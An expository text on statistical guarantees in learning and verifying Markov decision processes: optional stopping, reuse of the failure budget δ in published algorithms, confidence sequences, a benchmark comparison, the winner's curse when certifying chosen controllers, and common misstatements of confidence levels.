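Engineers rarely know beforehand how many tests they will need. They test for a while, compute a bound, and collect more data if it is too loose. A Clopper-Pearson or Hoeffding interval has guaranteed coverage only at a sample size fixed in advance, yet many published algorithms use the whole failure budget δ again each time they recompute the bound. Which bound is last depends on the data, so reporting only that one does not make errors in the earlier bounds irrelevant or justify reusing δ.

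### Repeated looks at a coin

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and computes a 95% interval for the probability of heads after every hundred tosses. She stops and announces that the coin is biased as soon as an interval excludes 0.5. Each interval has a 5% chance of excluding 0.5, but every look gives her another chance to be wrong. The table shows the total chance that she wrongly calls the coin biased, for equally spaced looks with many tosses between them.

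| Number of looks | Chance that at least one interval excludes the truth |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

Statisticians call this problem optional stopping. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated such probabilities exactly for coin tosses and studied normal and exponential data. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) repeated the coin calculation with 10,000 simulations and matched nearly all the 1969 values to the first significant figure.

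Medical researchers met the problem early because they want to stop a trial as soon as a treatment clearly works. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes the two-page note that explained it to doctors. McPherson showed that ten unadjusted looks at the data raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. The union bound would allow only 0.5% per look, which is too strict here because successive looks share most of their data, so their errors tend to coincide.

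The chance of error keeps rising towards 100% as the number of looks grows. After t tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads typically differs from 0.5 by about one standard error, which is 0.5/√t. The law of the iterated logarithm describes the largest deviations in a sequence of tosses that never ends. Measured in standard errors, they return again and again to about

√(2 ln ln t).

This grows without limit but extremely slowly, reaching 1.96 at about 900 tosses and 2.7 only at about 10¹⁷. A 95% interval extends a roughly constant number of standard errors either side of the observed frequency, so it will exclude the true value at some point if the tosses continue long enough. Choosing a smaller δ only delays this. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for website experiments with no time limit, where no constant significance threshold stays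 valid forever.

### The dispute over published algorithms

Kueffner and colleagues argue that this error invalidates the correctness proofs of most algorithms for learning and verifying MDPs. Like the 2019 algorithm, these alternate between sampling the system and solving an interval MDP until the interval for the value is narrow enough. Kueffner and colleagues list six works from 2021 to 2024 that use the whole δ in every round. The proofs assume that an error is no more likely in the round where the algorithm stops than in any other round, which isn't true in general. Of the comparable algorithms they survey, only Ashok and colleagues' 2019 algorithm divides δ among the rounds.

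Their counterexample has two steps. The first succeeds with probability p and otherwise leads to a dead end. The second always succeeds, so the value is p. The algorithm computes a Hoeffding interval for each step, multiplies the two, and stops when the result is narrower than ε. Suppose it keeps sampling the first step but samples the second so rarely that its interval stays at 0 to 1. The interval for the value then runs from 0 to U, where U is the upper end of the first step's interval. If ε equals p, the algorithm stops when U falls below p, which is exactly when the interval no longer contains p. By the law of the iterated logarithm, U eventually falls below p with probability 1, so the algorithm is certain to return a false bound.

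This shows that the proofs are invalid, but it is weak evidence about real use. It requires a tolerance that matches the unknown value, a sampler that neglects one step, and an enormous wait. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 split between the two steps, more than half of all executions would still be running after 10³⁴ samples.

Clopper-Pearson intervals can fail much sooner, and under an ordinary stopping rule. Kueffner and colleagues cite earlier statistical work that found this in certain settings, and a small calculation shows how it happens. Suppose a component fails with probability 0.052, and the tester recomputes a 95% interval after every test and stops once it is no wider than 0.05. Testing stops after 72 tests if there are no failures, and it can stop after 109 with one failure or 137 with two. In all three cases the whole interval lies below 0.052. One of these outcomes occurs about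 4.4% of the time, although a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval should lie below the true probability at most 2.5% of the time. Having unusually few failures early on narrows the interval, which ends testing before more typical results can correct it.

Kueffner and colleagues concede that they couldn't find a case where an existing program based on Hoeffding's inequality fails reliably, which they attribute to the inequality's extreme conservatism. Even for a fair coin, a 95% Hoeffding interval extends 2.7 standard errors either side of the estimate. With intervals that wide, the chance that any of twenty equally spaced checks excludes the true value is still below 5%. For a corridor segment that the robot crosses with probability 0.99, the interval extends more than 13 standard errors either side. Apart from the cut-off at 0 and 1, the width also depends only on the number of samples, so lucky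 results at a pair don't directly make testing end sooner.

Bounds already computed with these programs therefore probably hold far more often than δ requires. However, replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Clopper-Pearson intervals to save samples also removes much of the slack that has been hiding the error.

### Spending δ over a grid

The simplest repair applies the union bound over time. Before testing, the verifier fixes a list of sample sizes, called a grid, and a spending function, which gives the interval at each sample size a share of δ. The shares sum to at most δ, so the intervals on the grid are all correct with probability at least 1−δ, however many of them the engineers use. Between grid points, the verifier keeps the most recent interval. It can also use the overlap of all the intervals so far, because if they are all correct, each contains the true value.

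For the corridor, the engineers might plan three looks, after 250, 500 and 1,000 tests of each segment, and divide each segment's 0.5% equally among the looks. Planning the looks lets them stop early and lowers the guarantee only slightly. If they use all the tests, the guaranteed crossing probability is about 0.78, instead of the 0.80 they would get from a single look.

If there is no limit on the number of looks, the shares have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Kueffner and colleagues compare polynomial spending, such as shares proportional to 1/i², with exponential spending, such as shares of δ/2ⁱ. The i-th Hoeffding interval has half-width

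√( (ln(2/δ) + extra) / (2n) ),

where the extra term is the logarithm of the factor by which δ has shrunk. The table gives its main part for three grids. It also shows how many times wider the interval is than a single-look interval after about a million samples, with δ = 0.05.

| Looks at | Extra term, shares ∝ 1/i² | Relative width | Extra term, shares δ/2ⁱ | Relative width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
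| Every 100 samples | 2 ln(n/100) | 2.5 | 0.69 · n/100 | 43 |
| 100 · i² samples | ln(n/100) | 1.9 | 0.69 · √(n/100) | 4.4 |
| 100 · 2ⁱ samples | 2 ln log₂(n/100) | 1.6 | ln(n/100) | 1.9 |

Doubling the sample size between looks adds the least overhead under either spending rule, but the gaps between looks keep growing. An engineer who just misses the required precision at 800,000 samples has to wait until 1.6 million to check again.

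Exponential spending on an evenly spaced grid is the worst choice. The extra term grows in proportion to n, so the half-width in this example never falls below about 0.059. Kueffner and colleagues prove in general that such intervals don't shrink to zero, however much data the tester collects.

The 2019 experiments used this combination, with the share of δ halving after every 10,000 runs. For a state-action pair that each run visits once, the Hoeffding half-width can't fall below about 0.006. If only one run in a hundred reaches the pair, the limit is about 0.06. The guarantee remains valid, but the precision stops improving. Ashok and colleagues avoid this limit in their convergence proof by choosing a suitable number of runs for each phase.

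Their published results may not show this limit. Kueffner and colleagues found a bug that kept the original program from distributing the confidence properly, so some of the intervals published in 2019 may be narrower than the proof justifies. They don't say how much the bug changed the results.

### Confidence sequences

The union bound over time treats successive looks at the data as separate experiments, which makes the intervals wider than necessary. A confidence sequence avoids this by using a set of intervals, one for each sample size, that are all correct together with probability at least 1−δ. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs sequences whose widths shrink to zero under weak assumptions about the data.

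*Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes an ordinary confidence interval, which is correct with probability at least 1−δ at each fixed time t, from a confidence sequence, whose intervals are correct at every t simultaneously with probability at least 1−δ. The confidence sequence's guarantee holds under any stopping rule, because if every interval is correct, so is the one at which testing stops. Kueffner and colleagues also prove the converse. If the guarantee holds under every stopping rule, it holds under the rule "stop at the first wrong interval", so the probability that a wrong interval ever appears is at most δ.

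One way to build a confidence sequence for a coin or a single transition is to play the betting game behind the value-based test with only two outcomes. Before each test, the verifier predicts success with probability

u = (successes so far + 1) / (tests so far + 2).

For a candidate value q, the product M(q) gains a factor of u/q after each success and (1−u)/(1−q) after each failure. If q is the true probability, M(q) again behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1, plays only fair games and never goes into debt. Statisticians call such a process a test martingale.

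Ville's inequality, which limits the probability x that her money ever reaches 1/δ, has a short proof. Suppose she quits as soon as she has 1/δ. Her expected money under this rule is at least x/δ. No quitting rule can raise her expected money above the 1 she started with, so x/δ ≤ 1 and x ≤ δ.

As in the value-based test, the verifier rejects every q whose product exceeds 1/δ. The remaining values form an interval at every sample size, and these intervals are a confidence sequence.

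For this choice of predictions, the product has a simple form. The order of the results doesn't matter, and after k successes in t tests, q remains if

(t+1) · C(t,k) · qᵏ · (1−q)^(t−k) ≥ δ,

where C(t,k) is the number of ways to choose k tests out of t. In other words, q remains if the probability of exactly the observed count under q is at least δ/(t+1). For a corridor segment with 990 successes in 1,000 tests and δ = 0.05, this gives an interval of 0.972 to 0.998. The Clopper-Pearson interval, 0.982 to 0.995, is about half as wide but valid only if the engineers fixed the 1,000 in advance.

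With ten segments at δ = 0.005 each, the confidence sequence guarantees a crossing probability of about 0.73, compared with 0.80 for one planned look and 0.78 for three. Planning a few looks is therefore better for engineers who can commit to them. The confidence sequence is better when they can't say when or how often they will check.

The law of the iterated logarithm also implies that the half-width of any confidence sequence must shrink more slowly than 1/√t, by a factor of at least about √(ln ln t). Howard and colleagues reach this rate by "stitching", which divides δ over a grid of exponentially growing sample sizes and uses Ville's inequality to cover the sizes in between. The interval derived above has a factor of about √(ln t) instead, so it is wider for very long sequences. At ordinary sample sizes the constants matter more, and in Kueffner and colleagues' benchmark, simple tests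 of this type needed fewer samples than the stitched sequences.

Some systems have to act on every interim result. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) considers a Mars rover that has to stay on safe ground while learning which ground is safe. The rover knows where each action leads, but not how safe or scientifically valuable each place is. The paper's bounds on safety and reward hold for all places and all time steps together, with probability at least 1−δ. The rover can therefore choose each move from the latest bounds without weakening the guarantee.

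### Dividing δ over states before time

A verifier with many state-action pairs has to divide δ over both the pairs and time. The usual algorithms divide it over time first, giving each round a share of δ that the verifier then splits among the pairs. Kueffner and colleagues reverse the order. They give each pair a fixed share of δ for the whole test programme and use that share to build a confidence sequence that advances only when the tester samples that pair.

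The order in which the verifier divides δ matters most for pairs that runs rarely reach. Suppose that 1,000 pairs share δ = 0.05 and each round gets half the share of the previous round. If the tester first reaches a pair in round 20, the halving has already divided the pair's share by about a million. After 100 samples with about equal numbers of successes and failures, its Hoeffding interval has a half-width of 0.35. If the verifier divides δ over the pairs first, the pair still has its full share when the tester reaches it, and the confidence sequence derived above has a half-width of about 0.25 with the same samples. A Hoeffding interval in round 20 would need about 200 samples to be that narrow.

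The bounds are also valid after every sample, so the verifier can update them without waiting for the end of a round. Kueffner and colleagues alternate single runs with local updates of the value, and choose the actions that currently look best, which directs sampling towards the parts of the model that affect the answer. Their method still uses the union bound to divide the error probability over the pairs, so it reduces only the looseness that comes from dividing it over time.

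### The benchmark behind the factor of 50

Kueffner and colleagues report that their implementation needs 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art. They ran each of twenty methods ten times per model, with a limit of 120 seconds per run, and averaged the number of samples. They list fifteen models, with between 62 and 345,120 states, but mention 320 combinations of model and method, which would mean sixteen models. The required confidence was 90% or 99%, and the required precision ranged from 0.05 to 0.9.

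For each model, they divided each method's sample count by that of the best method. A method's score is the geometric mean of these ratios over all models, so a score of 1 would mean the method was the best on every model.

| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Value test, which bounds the average value of a pair's successors | 1.3 |
| Test martingales for single transitions | 1.5 |
| Clopper-Pearson on an exponential grid, δ divided over states first | 1.6 |
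| Conventional rounds, Clopper-Pearson, shares ∝ 1/i² | 5.9 |
| Conventional rounds, Hoeffding, shares ∝ 1/i² | 6.8 |
| Conventional rounds, Hoeffding, shares δ/2ⁱ | 22 |
| Reimplemented 2019 method | 50 |

The factor of 50 compares the 2019 method with whichever method was best on each model. Compared with the value test alone, the factor is 50/1.3, or about 38. It also combines several changes, which the table partly separates:

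- Moving from the 2019 method to conventional rounds with the same interval and the same halving of δ saves a factor of 2.3. The two differ in the length of the rounds and in how they choose actions.
- Using a slower spending rule with its own grid saves a factor of 3.2.
- Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Clopper-Pearson saves only 1.15.
- Dividing δ over states first, with continual updates, saves 3.7.
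- Using the value test instead of gridded Clopper-Pearson saves 1.2.

Most of the improvement therefore comes from how the algorithms divide δ over time and how soon they can use new data, and much less comes from the mathematics of martingales. A user who finds the value test hard to implement can get most of the benefit from Clopper-Pearson intervals on a grid. The continual updates also change which actions the tester tries, and this better-directed sampling accounts for part of the saving of 3.7. Kueffner and colleagues suspect that it is the reason for the advantage.

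Results for individual models vary widely around the average. On a model of the CSMA network protocol, the value test took about 21,000 samples and the best conventional method 27,000, while the 2019 method took 390,000. On a pursuit game, the three methods took about 0.3 million, 4.5 million and 10 million samples, respectively.

The scores also depend on how Kueffner and colleagues treated failures. They assigned any run that exceeded the time limit twice the worst sample count on that model, an arbitrary penalty. The value test timed out on one model, and without that model its score would be 1.1. Kueffner and colleagues kept the 2019 method's long rounds, which put it at a disadvantage, but they also helped it by fixing the bug and adding the graph-based savings of Meggendorfer and colleagues.

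### Learning that can stop at any time

An algorithm called "anytime" doesn't always come with a statistical guarantee. In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) use the word for an algorithm that the user can interrupt at any moment to get a robust policy and its worst-case value on the current interval MDP. Ashok and colleagues also call their algorithm anytime, but they prove that the interval it returns on interruption is correct with probability at least 1−δ. Suilen and colleagues, whose paper is one of the six on Kueffner and colleagues' list, don't prove such a guarantee.

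They offer two kinds of interval. The first comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a guarantee for a given number of samples. But the algorithm can stop automatically once the worst-case value meets the user's threshold, the same kind of rule that misled the coin-tosser. The printed formula also divides the half-width of each interval by the number of transitions, when it should divide the error probability. Taken literally, it would make the intervals narrower as the model grows, and the guarantee wouldn't follow. This may be only a slip in the notation.

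The second kind, the linearly updating interval, comes from Bayesian statistics. Each transition starts with a prior interval from a to b and a strength n, which states how many samples the prior is worth. After k occurrences in N new samples, the ends become

(n·a + k)/(n + N) and (n·b + k)/(n + N).

In the full version, the strength is a range. If new data conflict with the current interval, the interval can widen again, whereas a Hoeffding interval never widens as samples accumulate. Suilen and colleagues designed it this way so that the model could recover from a wrong prior.

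These intervals aren't confidence intervals. With a fixed strength, their width shrinks as 1/N, while the error of the observed frequency shrinks only as 1/√N, so more data make them less likely to contain the true probability. If an interval starts as 0 to 1 with strength 10, then after 10,000 tosses of a fair coin it is about 0.001 wide and contains 0.5 only about 9% of the time.

Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that a model learned this way isn't guaranteed to include the true MDP, but report that it has been tighter in experiments while remaining sound. In their own experiments they set the strength to 0, and the formula as printed then gives the frequency k/N for both ends. Such a model may well lead to a good policy, but the verifier can't attach a confidence level to its predicted value.

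### When the probabilities change

All the guarantees so far, including the confidence sequence that lets testers use the results to decide when to stop, assume that a state-action pair behaves the same way throughout testing. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels wear out, and its chance of crossing a segment falls from 0.99 to 0.95 after the first 1,000 tests. If the first 1,000 tests give 990 successes and the next 1,000 give 950, the total is 1,940 out of 2,000. The confidence sequence derived above then gives an interval of 0.953 to 0.983, which contains neither the old probability nor the new one.

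Suilen and colleagues present their linearly updating intervals as a remedy because these can follow a change. They say Hoeffding's inequality can't be adapted this way because it assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution. In fact, the inequality also holds for independent samples whose probabilities differ, but it then bounds the average probability over the test period. For the worn robot, that average is 0.97, but the engineers need the current value.

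A confidence sequence can at least reveal a large change. If the probability is constant, then with probability at least 1−δ every interval in the sequence contains it, so all the intervals overlap. Two intervals that don't overlap are therefore evidence that the probability has changed. In the example, such a pair would typically take up to 3,000 tests to appear after the wear set in, and the robot would be in use with an outdated guarantee until then.

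To make a claim about the current probability, the engineers need an assumption about how fast it can change. Suppose that it changes by at most r from one test to the next, and they use only the last W tests, with W fixed in advance. The current probability then differs from the average over those tests by at most about rW/2. Adding this to the Hoeffding half-width gives a total margin of

√( ln(2/δ) / (2W) ) + rW/2.

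The first term falls as W grows and the second rises. With r = one in a million and δ = 0.05, the margin is smallest, at 0.018, when W is about 12,000 tests. Including older tests would make the bound worse. More testing can't reduce the margin under this method unless the engineers can justify a smaller r.

The calculation covers a single claim. If the engineers renew that claim after every W tests, each renewal needs its own share of δ, and the sample size no longer grows to offset the smaller shares. With shares of δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on, the Hoeffding half-width doubles by the thousandth renewal, which is tolerable for most systems. Kueffner and colleagues leave changing probabilities to future work.

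## Choosing and certifying a controller on the same data

Engineers often learn a model to pick a controller, and they pick the one that looks best on the data. Whether they can certify it on the same data depends on how they computed the confidence level.

Suppose twenty controllers all get the robot to its dock with the same probability. The engineers test each controller separately and compute a 95% lower bound for it, using a method whose bound is too high exactly 5% of the time. They install the controller with the highest bound and report that bound. Because the true values are equal, the highest bound is too high whenever any of the twenty is, which happens with probability

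1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A claim made at 95% confidence is therefore false about 64% of the time. If each controller's true success probability is 0.90 and each gets 1,000 runs, the controller with the most successes typically has about 918, which gives a lower bound of about 0.902, above the true probability.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. The option may have come first because it is good or because its estimate happened to be too high. The paper illustrated this with three options whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. A correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced most of the original figures for the expected disappointment, which were too small because of a simulation error.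 With a gap of 1 between neighbouring true values, for example, the figure rose from 0.22 to 0.54. The table gives some of the corrected values.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse is worst when the options are nearly equal. If one is clearly better, it is usually chosen because it is better, and errors in the other estimates hardly matter.

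An optimiser that solves an MDP makes a choice like this in every state. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, measured the effect using the records of a mail-order firm with 1.72 million customers. Their model has 64 states, and the policy decides whether to send a customer each catalogue. They treated the estimates from the full data as the truth. For the firm's existing policy, estimates from small subsamples averaged $28.65 per customer, close to the true $28.54. They then optimised a policy on 1% of the data and compared the model's prediction for it with an estimate from the other 99%. The prediction was about $2 too high, or about 6.3% of the best achievable value of $33.59. This is a serious error, because the most that any policy could gain over the existing one was about $5.

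### Why a model-wide set survives the choice

A verifier who uses an interval MDP doesn't have this problem. Let M be the true model and U the uncertainty set, which contains M with probability at least 1−δ. For a policy π, let V_M(π) be its true value and V_U(π) its robust value.

Whenever this event occurs, V_U(π) ≤ V_M(π), because M is one of the models in the set. The event is the same for every policy, so

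P( for every policy π, V_U(π) ≤ V_M(π) ) ≥ 1−δ.

The engineers can pick a policy in any way after seeing the data. They can maximise the robust value, maximise the estimated value, or try a thousand policies and keep the cheapest. If U contains M, the inequality holds for all policies at once, including the one they picked. So if they report that policy's robust value as its bound, the chance that the bound is false is still at most δ.

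The twenty separate tests support only a weaker statement. Writing L(π) for the lower bound from the test of π, it is

for every policy π, P( L(π) ≤ V_M(π) ) ≥ 1−δ.

The two statements differ in the order of "for every policy" and "with probability". In the weaker one, each policy can have its own set of misleading data, with probability up to δ, and choosing the policy with the highest bound tends to select one whose data are misleading. In the stronger one, a single set of misleading data, with total probability δ, covers the false bounds of all policies.

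Published theorems don't always make the order of the quantifiers obvious. In their 2026 work on shared parameters, Schnitzer and colleagues first prove that their set contains the true parameters with probability at least 1−δ. They then state the consequence in the weaker order, "for any policy", and apply it to the policy they optimised on the set. The first result justifies this step, which the second alone would not.

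Choosing among the controllers requires no further correction only because the set already divides δ among its intervals. If the twenty controllers use separate parts of the model, with one uncertain step each, the set needs twenty intervals, each with a δ/20 share of δ. The engineers could have obtained the same bounds by dividing δ equally among the controllers.

### How the protection gets lost

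The simplest way to lose the guarantee is to report the policy's value on the estimated model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) surveys 55 papers from ten years of the journal *Management Science* that estimate a model, optimise a decision on it and report an improvement. Of these, 53 evaluated the new policy on an estimated model, and 35 of those 53 used the same model that had produced the policy. Nine reported confidence intervals, but none of the intervals allowed for the optimisation. The survey covers a single journal and mostly concerns pricing and healthcare, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is in verification.

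A second mistake is to pick a route from the test results, drop the transitions on the other routes as irrelevant, and give all of δ to the chosen route. The guarantee then fails, as it did in the earlier case of ten equally good routes, because the choice of which transitions to drop was based on the test results rather than the graph.

The engineers can also make this mistake when they define the states. Suppose the warehouse operates twenty hours a day, and the time of day makes no difference to the robot. After testing, the engineers notice that the robot did especially well between three and four in the afternoon. They make that hour a separate state, compute a 95% bound from its tests, and program the robot to travel only then. If they would have picked a different hour had its tests gone best, the error rate is again about 64%. The proof for interval MDPs assumes that the engineers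 chose the states without using the test results.

A fixed policy that passes in 59 out of 59 sampled environments fails in at most 5% of all environments, with 95% confidence. Suppose instead that a program searches a thousand policies for one that passes in all 59, and that each policy fails in 10% of environments, independently of the others. A given policy passes in all 59 with probability 0.9⁵⁹, or about 0.2%, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does is about 86%, and the program would then certify a failure rate of at most 5% for a policy whose actual rate is 10%.

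More flexible policies make this problem worse. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* notes that the best policy for a given set of sampled environments may need unlimited memory, but that such policies do worse in new environments. It compares this to overfitting. Cubuktepe and colleagues avoid the problem because they don't fit any one policy to the sample.

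### Paying for the choice

If the engineers can list their K candidates beforehand, they can use a union bound over the list, which gives each candidate's bound a failure probability of δ/K. For twenty controllers and δ = 0.05, a one-sided Hoeffding bound then needs twice as many runs per controller for the same margin. For the thousand drone policies, the engineers need 194 environments instead of 59. K must include every policy that the search could have returned on some data set, even those it never examined on the actual data.

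For larger searches, the usual remedy is to test the chosen policy on fresh data. Mannor and colleagues determine the policy from a calibration sample and use a separate validation sample only to evaluate it. Because the policy doesn't depend on the validation data, an ordinary bound for a fixed policy is valid. But if the engineers change the policy after a disappointing result and retest it on the same validation data, they are again choosing among candidates with the data they use to certify the choice.

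Schnitzer and colleagues ran this kind of fresh test on 300 environments they had kept for certification, so their guarantee doesn't depend on how the policy was learned. They could therefore also certify policies from robust meta-reinforcement learning, which trains one policy on many environments but had no guarantee for new ones.

A fresh test is harder when the engineers have only old records. If past operators chose actions at random with known probabilities, the verifier can reweight the held-out runs to represent the new policy, a method called inverse probability weighting. This needs no model of the transitions, but the estimates can be very imprecise. Suppose the old robot chose between two actions with equal probability on each of ten segments. On average, only one complete crossing in 1,024 would match the new policy on every segment, so 20,000 recorded runs would contain fewer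 than twenty such crossings.

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes accounting for the later test when choosing the policy. Without access to the test outcomes, the optimiser balances the policy's expected value against how clearly the test is likely to show an improvement over the existing policy. Portugaly (2018), in *Unbiased Estimation of the Value of an Optimized Policy*, replaces a single fixed split with many policies learned on random subsets of the data, and evaluates each record using only the policies learned without it. This gives an unbiased estimate of the value but not a confidence bound, and the overlap between the subsets makes a valid bound harder to derive.

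The engineers can also optimise on all the sampled environments and correct for it by counting how many of them determined the policy. Suppose the optimiser would have returned the same policy from just k of the N environments, perhaps the k most difficult ones. For any particular choice of k environments, the other N − k are a fresh test. If the policy fails in more than a share ε of all environments, it passes this test with probability at most (1−ε)^(N−k). There are C(N,k) ways to choose the k environments, and k can be anything from 0 to N − 1, so a union bound over all the possibilities gives

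N · C(N,k) · (1−ε)^(N−k) = δ.

With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the failing share is 0.017 for k = 1, 0.039 for k = 5 and 0.10 for k = 20, compared with 0.003 for a policy fixed in advance. Campi and Garatti developed bounds of this kind. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* applies a 2022 version to a policy that it improves step by step on the worst of the sampled environments.

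Splitting the data can give a better bound than counting the environments that determine the policy. Suppose the engineers have 600 environments, know each one exactly, and set δ to 0.05. If they learn on 300 and the policy passes in the other 300, they can bound the share of environments where it fails at 0.010. If they learn on all 600 and five of them determine the policy, the counting formula gives 0.060. The scenario theorem for convex problems is sharper, but it still gives 0.015 with five optimised quantities, and choosing a policy is rarely a convex problem. The main argument for counting is that a policy learned on 600 environments may be better than one learned on 300.

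### Splitting the data or covering the whole model?

For a single unknown system, the engineers can split the data or use all of it to build a model-wide set. The corridor example shows how much they lose either way. Suppose the robot can drive fast or slowly on each of the ten segments and gets through each with probability 0.99 at either speed. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, all with a true value of about 0.904, and the engineers can afford 20,000 segment tests. The table shows typical lower bounds from one-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals with a total δ of 0.05. As before, the engineers assemble crossings from segment tests in an order fixed in advance.

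| Method | Typical lower bound |
| --- | --- |
| Choose on all the tests, then assemble 1,000 crossings from the same tests | 0.905, invalid |
| Model-wide set from all the tests, δ divided among twenty state-action pairs | 0.82 |
| Choose on half the tests, build an interval model from the other half | 0.75 |
| Choose on half the tests, assemble 500 crossings from the other half | 0.88 |
| Choose on 10,000 tests, then spend 10,000 new ones on the chosen policy | 0.89 |
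| Assemble 1,000 crossings for every policy, δ divided among all 1,024 | 0.88 |

The first claim is false about half the time. At each segment, the engineers pick the speed with fewer observed failures, typically about 8 in 1,000 when the true rate is 10 in 1,000. This raises the estimated crossing probability to 0.92, so subtracting the ordinary margin of error no longer brings the bound below the true probability.

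Splitting the data weakens the guarantee if the verifier then builds another interval model from the second half. The chosen policy uses only ten of the twenty pairs, so each gets twice the share of δ. This narrows the intervals by a few per cent, while halving the number of tests widens them by about 40%. Splitting helps when the verifier uses the second half to bound the value of the chosen policy directly, which avoids assuming the worst end of every interval at once.

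The approach in the last row doesn't set aside any data. It can use the same 20,000 tests for all 1,024 policies because the union bound doesn't require the policies' results to be independent.

In a model with loops, the engineers can't assemble crossings this way and would have to test the chosen policy in complete runs. The example also favors splitting because all the policies are equally good, so choosing on less data does no harm. In the mail-order data, policies learned from a fifth of the records were worth about 0.9% less than the best policy.

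### When both halves share the same mistake

Splitting the data removes the part of the curse that comes from random error. Mannor and colleagues warn that splitting fails if the engineers fit a formula of the wrong form, because the fits to both halves then contain the same error.

Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme case. The true benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose until the dose reaches 99% of its maximum, then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line through the origin fits these data almost perfectly. The optimiser therefore chooses the maximum dose and predicts 99.5% of the highest possible benefit, but the true benefit is zero. However a large data set is split, both halves give the same line, so the second half confirms the prediction. They also show that the same error can occur even when the formula has the right form, if the fitting method deliberately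 pulls uncertain estimates towards zero.

Their second test concerns refugee matching, where programs assign refugees to cities to increase employment. Published evaluations had estimated gains of 22–75%, using models to predict what would have happened in other cities. Bastani and colleagues simulated a similar setting in which no assignment could do better than a random one, and the usual method still produced estimated gains of around 60%. The simulation shows that the published estimates couldn't be used to tell a large gain from none, though the real programs may still have increased employment. Before publishing their criticism, Bastani and colleagues sent it to the teams behind two of the evaluations, and one team responded with new estimates that don't rely on a predictive model.

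Estimating an MDP's transition probabilities from frequencies doesn't assume a formula, but the states can omit something that matters, such as whether the corridor robot in the earlier example has been bumped out of line. Suppose the bumps happen only when the robot drives fast, and driving fast gets an aligned robot through a segment with probability 0.995 instead of 0.99. The segment tests all start with an aligned robot, so the best controller under the model always drives fast, with a predicted crossing probability of 0.95. The true probability is about 0.80, while driving slowly would have given 0.90. A second set of segment tests would give similar results, and a model-wide confidence set wouldn't reveal the error either. To find it, the engineers would have to run the chosen controller through the whole corridor.

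## Stating the overall confidence correctly

The engineers can certify that the corridor robot crosses with probability at least 0.80, at 95% confidence. Written out in full, their claim would read:

> We tested each of the ten segments 1,000 times, a number we fixed beforehand. From the results we calculated that the robot crosses the whole corridor with probability at least 0.80. Whatever the true crossing probabilities are, our procedure gives a bound that is too high in at most 5% of test programmes. This 5% limit applies to all the bounds we calculate from the ten segments' confidence intervals, taken together. We assume that the tests were independent, that a segment's crossing probability stays constant and doesn't depend on how the robot got through earlier segments, and that the robot will operate in the conditions we tested.

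In symbols, let D be the test data, L the bound calculated from D, and V the true value. The claim is

P( for every policy π and property φ, L(D, π, φ) ≤ V(π, φ) ) ≥ 1−δ.

Only D is random here. V is a probability over runs of the robot, but it has one fixed, unknown value for each policy and property. With a single speed, the corridor has only one policy. If the engineers had tested two speeds and divided δ among all twenty state-action pairs, the statement would cover all 1,024 policies.

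### Four misstatements

The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure, so reporting it as "the system is 95% safe" is a mistake. The certified robot may still get stuck on one run in five. Notation makes this mistake easier, because some authors call δ the confidence and others use the word for 1−δ. Meggendorfer and colleagues, for example, write that the interval for their die is correct with probability at least δ = 0.1, when they mean 1−δ = 0.9.

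A 95% confidence level means that, before the data arrive, the procedure has at least a 95% chance of producing a correct interval. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* uses the name Fundamental Confidence Fallacy for the mistake of applying that 95% to a particular interval after it has been computed. For example, suppose the engineers ignore the tests and roll a twenty-sided die. If it shows 20, they report that the robot always crosses, and otherwise they report that it crosses with probability at least 0. Their report is correct at least 95% of the time, but anyone who reads it can tell at once whether to believe it.

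The mistake also matters with sensible procedures. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 robots, of which ten meet a required crossing probability of 0.80 and the rest fall just short. The engineers certify every robot whose 95% lower bound reaches 0.80. About 50 of the 990 inadequate robots are certified by chance. Even if all ten good robots are certified too, about five certificates in six are false, although the procedure made a false claim about only 5% of the robots. To work out the chance that a particular certificate is right, a buyer needs to know how common good robots are, which a Bayesian prior expresses.

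*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found misreadings of confidence intervals in every population studied, including highly educated people with long experience. Specialists also make this mistake in formal definitions. Meggendorfer and colleagues, for example, define their estimation problem as finding an interval that contains p with probability at least 1−δ *given* the observed frequency. But the frequency and the number of tests determine the interval, which then either contains p or doesn't, so only the interval from 0 to 1 could meet this condition for every p. The usual condition leaves out "given the observed frequency". The Clopper-Pearson interval, one of the methods they recommend, meets that condition, which is all the verification proof needs.

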